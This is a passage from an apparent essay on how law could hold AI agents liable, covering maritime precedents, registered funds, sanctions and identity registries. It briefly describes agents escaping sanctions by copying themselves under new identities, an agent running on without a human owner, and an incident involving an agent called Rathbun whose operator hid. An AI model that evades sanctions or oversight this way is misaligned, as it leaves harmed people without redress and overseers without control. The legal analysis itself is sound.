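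Their chief precedent is the law of the sea. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country, so courts allow a claim against the ship itself. An official can arrest the ship, and if the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell it to pay the claim. New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017 to recognise it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. Neither status depended on a belief that the ship or the river was conscious.

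Leibo and colleagues consider the simpler plan of requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian, roughly as matplotlib did, but doubt that it will be enough. An owner can argue that he neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Courts and legislatures can reject that argument, as in Hamm and California. But an owner may also hide, as Rathbun's operator did, or die while the agent keeps running by earning its own server fees. A missing owner is a harder problem, and it is the case that the ship analogy fits best.

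A ship, however, knows nothing about maritime law. If it can be a defendant, legal standing doesn't require understanding, and a model's acquiring that standing would be no evidence that it understood anything. This counts against Fenoglio's view that understanding is itself a status people confer. It also means the proposal is only a partial answer to Knowlton. A community could decide to give a machine the title of judge, but Hart's theory depends on whether the holders of the office accept its rules, and giving a machine the title can't make it accept them.

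The proposal is more useful for promises, because it could create an agent that others can still hold to its word on the due date. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents could have registered funds to cover the damage they cause, adapting the *peculium*, money that Roman owners allowed slaves to trade with and that limited the owner's liability. A supplier who received "we promise to pay on Friday" from such an agent could claim against its fund. The agent would owe the money in its own name, but only up to the amount in the fund. If the fund held £10,000 and the agent broke a contract worth £50,000, the supplier would bear the other £40,000.

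### Sanctions for something that people can copy or reset

Leibo and colleagues write that sanctions can deter others, satisfy people's wish for justice, and remove or correct a faulty agent. Removal and correction are fairly easy to achieve with a machine, since a court could order a company to withdraw or retrain it. Unlike punishing a person, retraining a model would change every copy at once, including copies that had done nothing wrong.

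Deterrence requires that the agent have something to lose and be unable to leave the loss behind. People can't easily change their faces or their families, a difficulty that Leibo and colleagues call "identity friction". An agent may be able to copy itself and return under another name, like the owner of a bankrupt firm who opens a new one next door. Suppose an agent that chooses only by expected cost could gain $g$ from a breach. If $q$ is the chance that someone catches it, $S$ the sanction and $c$ the cost of starting again under a new identity, it will keep the rule only when

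$$q\,\min(S,c)>g.$$

If an agent can gain £50 by breaking a rule, with a one-half chance of being detected and fined £1,000, its expected loss is £500, which should deter it. But if a new account costs £5, the agent can abandon the old one before paying the fine, and the expected loss drops to £2.50. A refundable deposit of £1,000 for each identity would restore the deterrent, because an agent that left without paying the fine would forfeit its deposit and need another to return.

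Before anyone can sanction an artificial agent, somebody has to decide which thing to sanction. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects each action by an AI to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable goals. Both are difficult to establish for the agent Rathbun. The Decoder reports that its operator switched it between several AI models, so blaming the model that wrote the post might miss the one that planned it. Closing the account would stop the agent from posting under that name but leave its instructions intact. Punishing the operator would require finding him.

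*How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. The AIs in control would need its resources to achieve their goals, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and the corporation would become a coherent unit that responds to liability. This prediction about incentives assumes that AIs have goals stable enough to protect. Those who deny that models have any interests would dispute that assumption.

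Leibo and colleagues describe two broader designs. In the first, each agent has a permanent identifier, and a registry can revoke its licence to trade. Other agents would then refuse to deal with it, much as medieval communities shut out an outlaw. The second design defines an agent by its relationships, such as who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. If the agent does harm, its supervisors face closer monitoring too, and a fresh copy can't start work until someone agrees to vouch for it. The second design suits copied agents better, because a copy can have the same abilities as the original without anyone being willing to take responsibility for it. The matplotlib rule applied the same idea on a smaller scale.

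Resetting creates a different difficulty, because an agent restored to its state before a breach has no record of what it did, and a reproach will teach it nothing unless someone explains the history. Companies can keep promises that nobody on the current staff remembers making, because their records and bank accounts outlast the people. Likewise, an agent with a registered name and a deposit could still owe a neighbour the return of his ladder after its operator had wiped its memory. The neighbour could claim the price of a new ladder, but registration would not make the agent feel bad about failing to return the old one.
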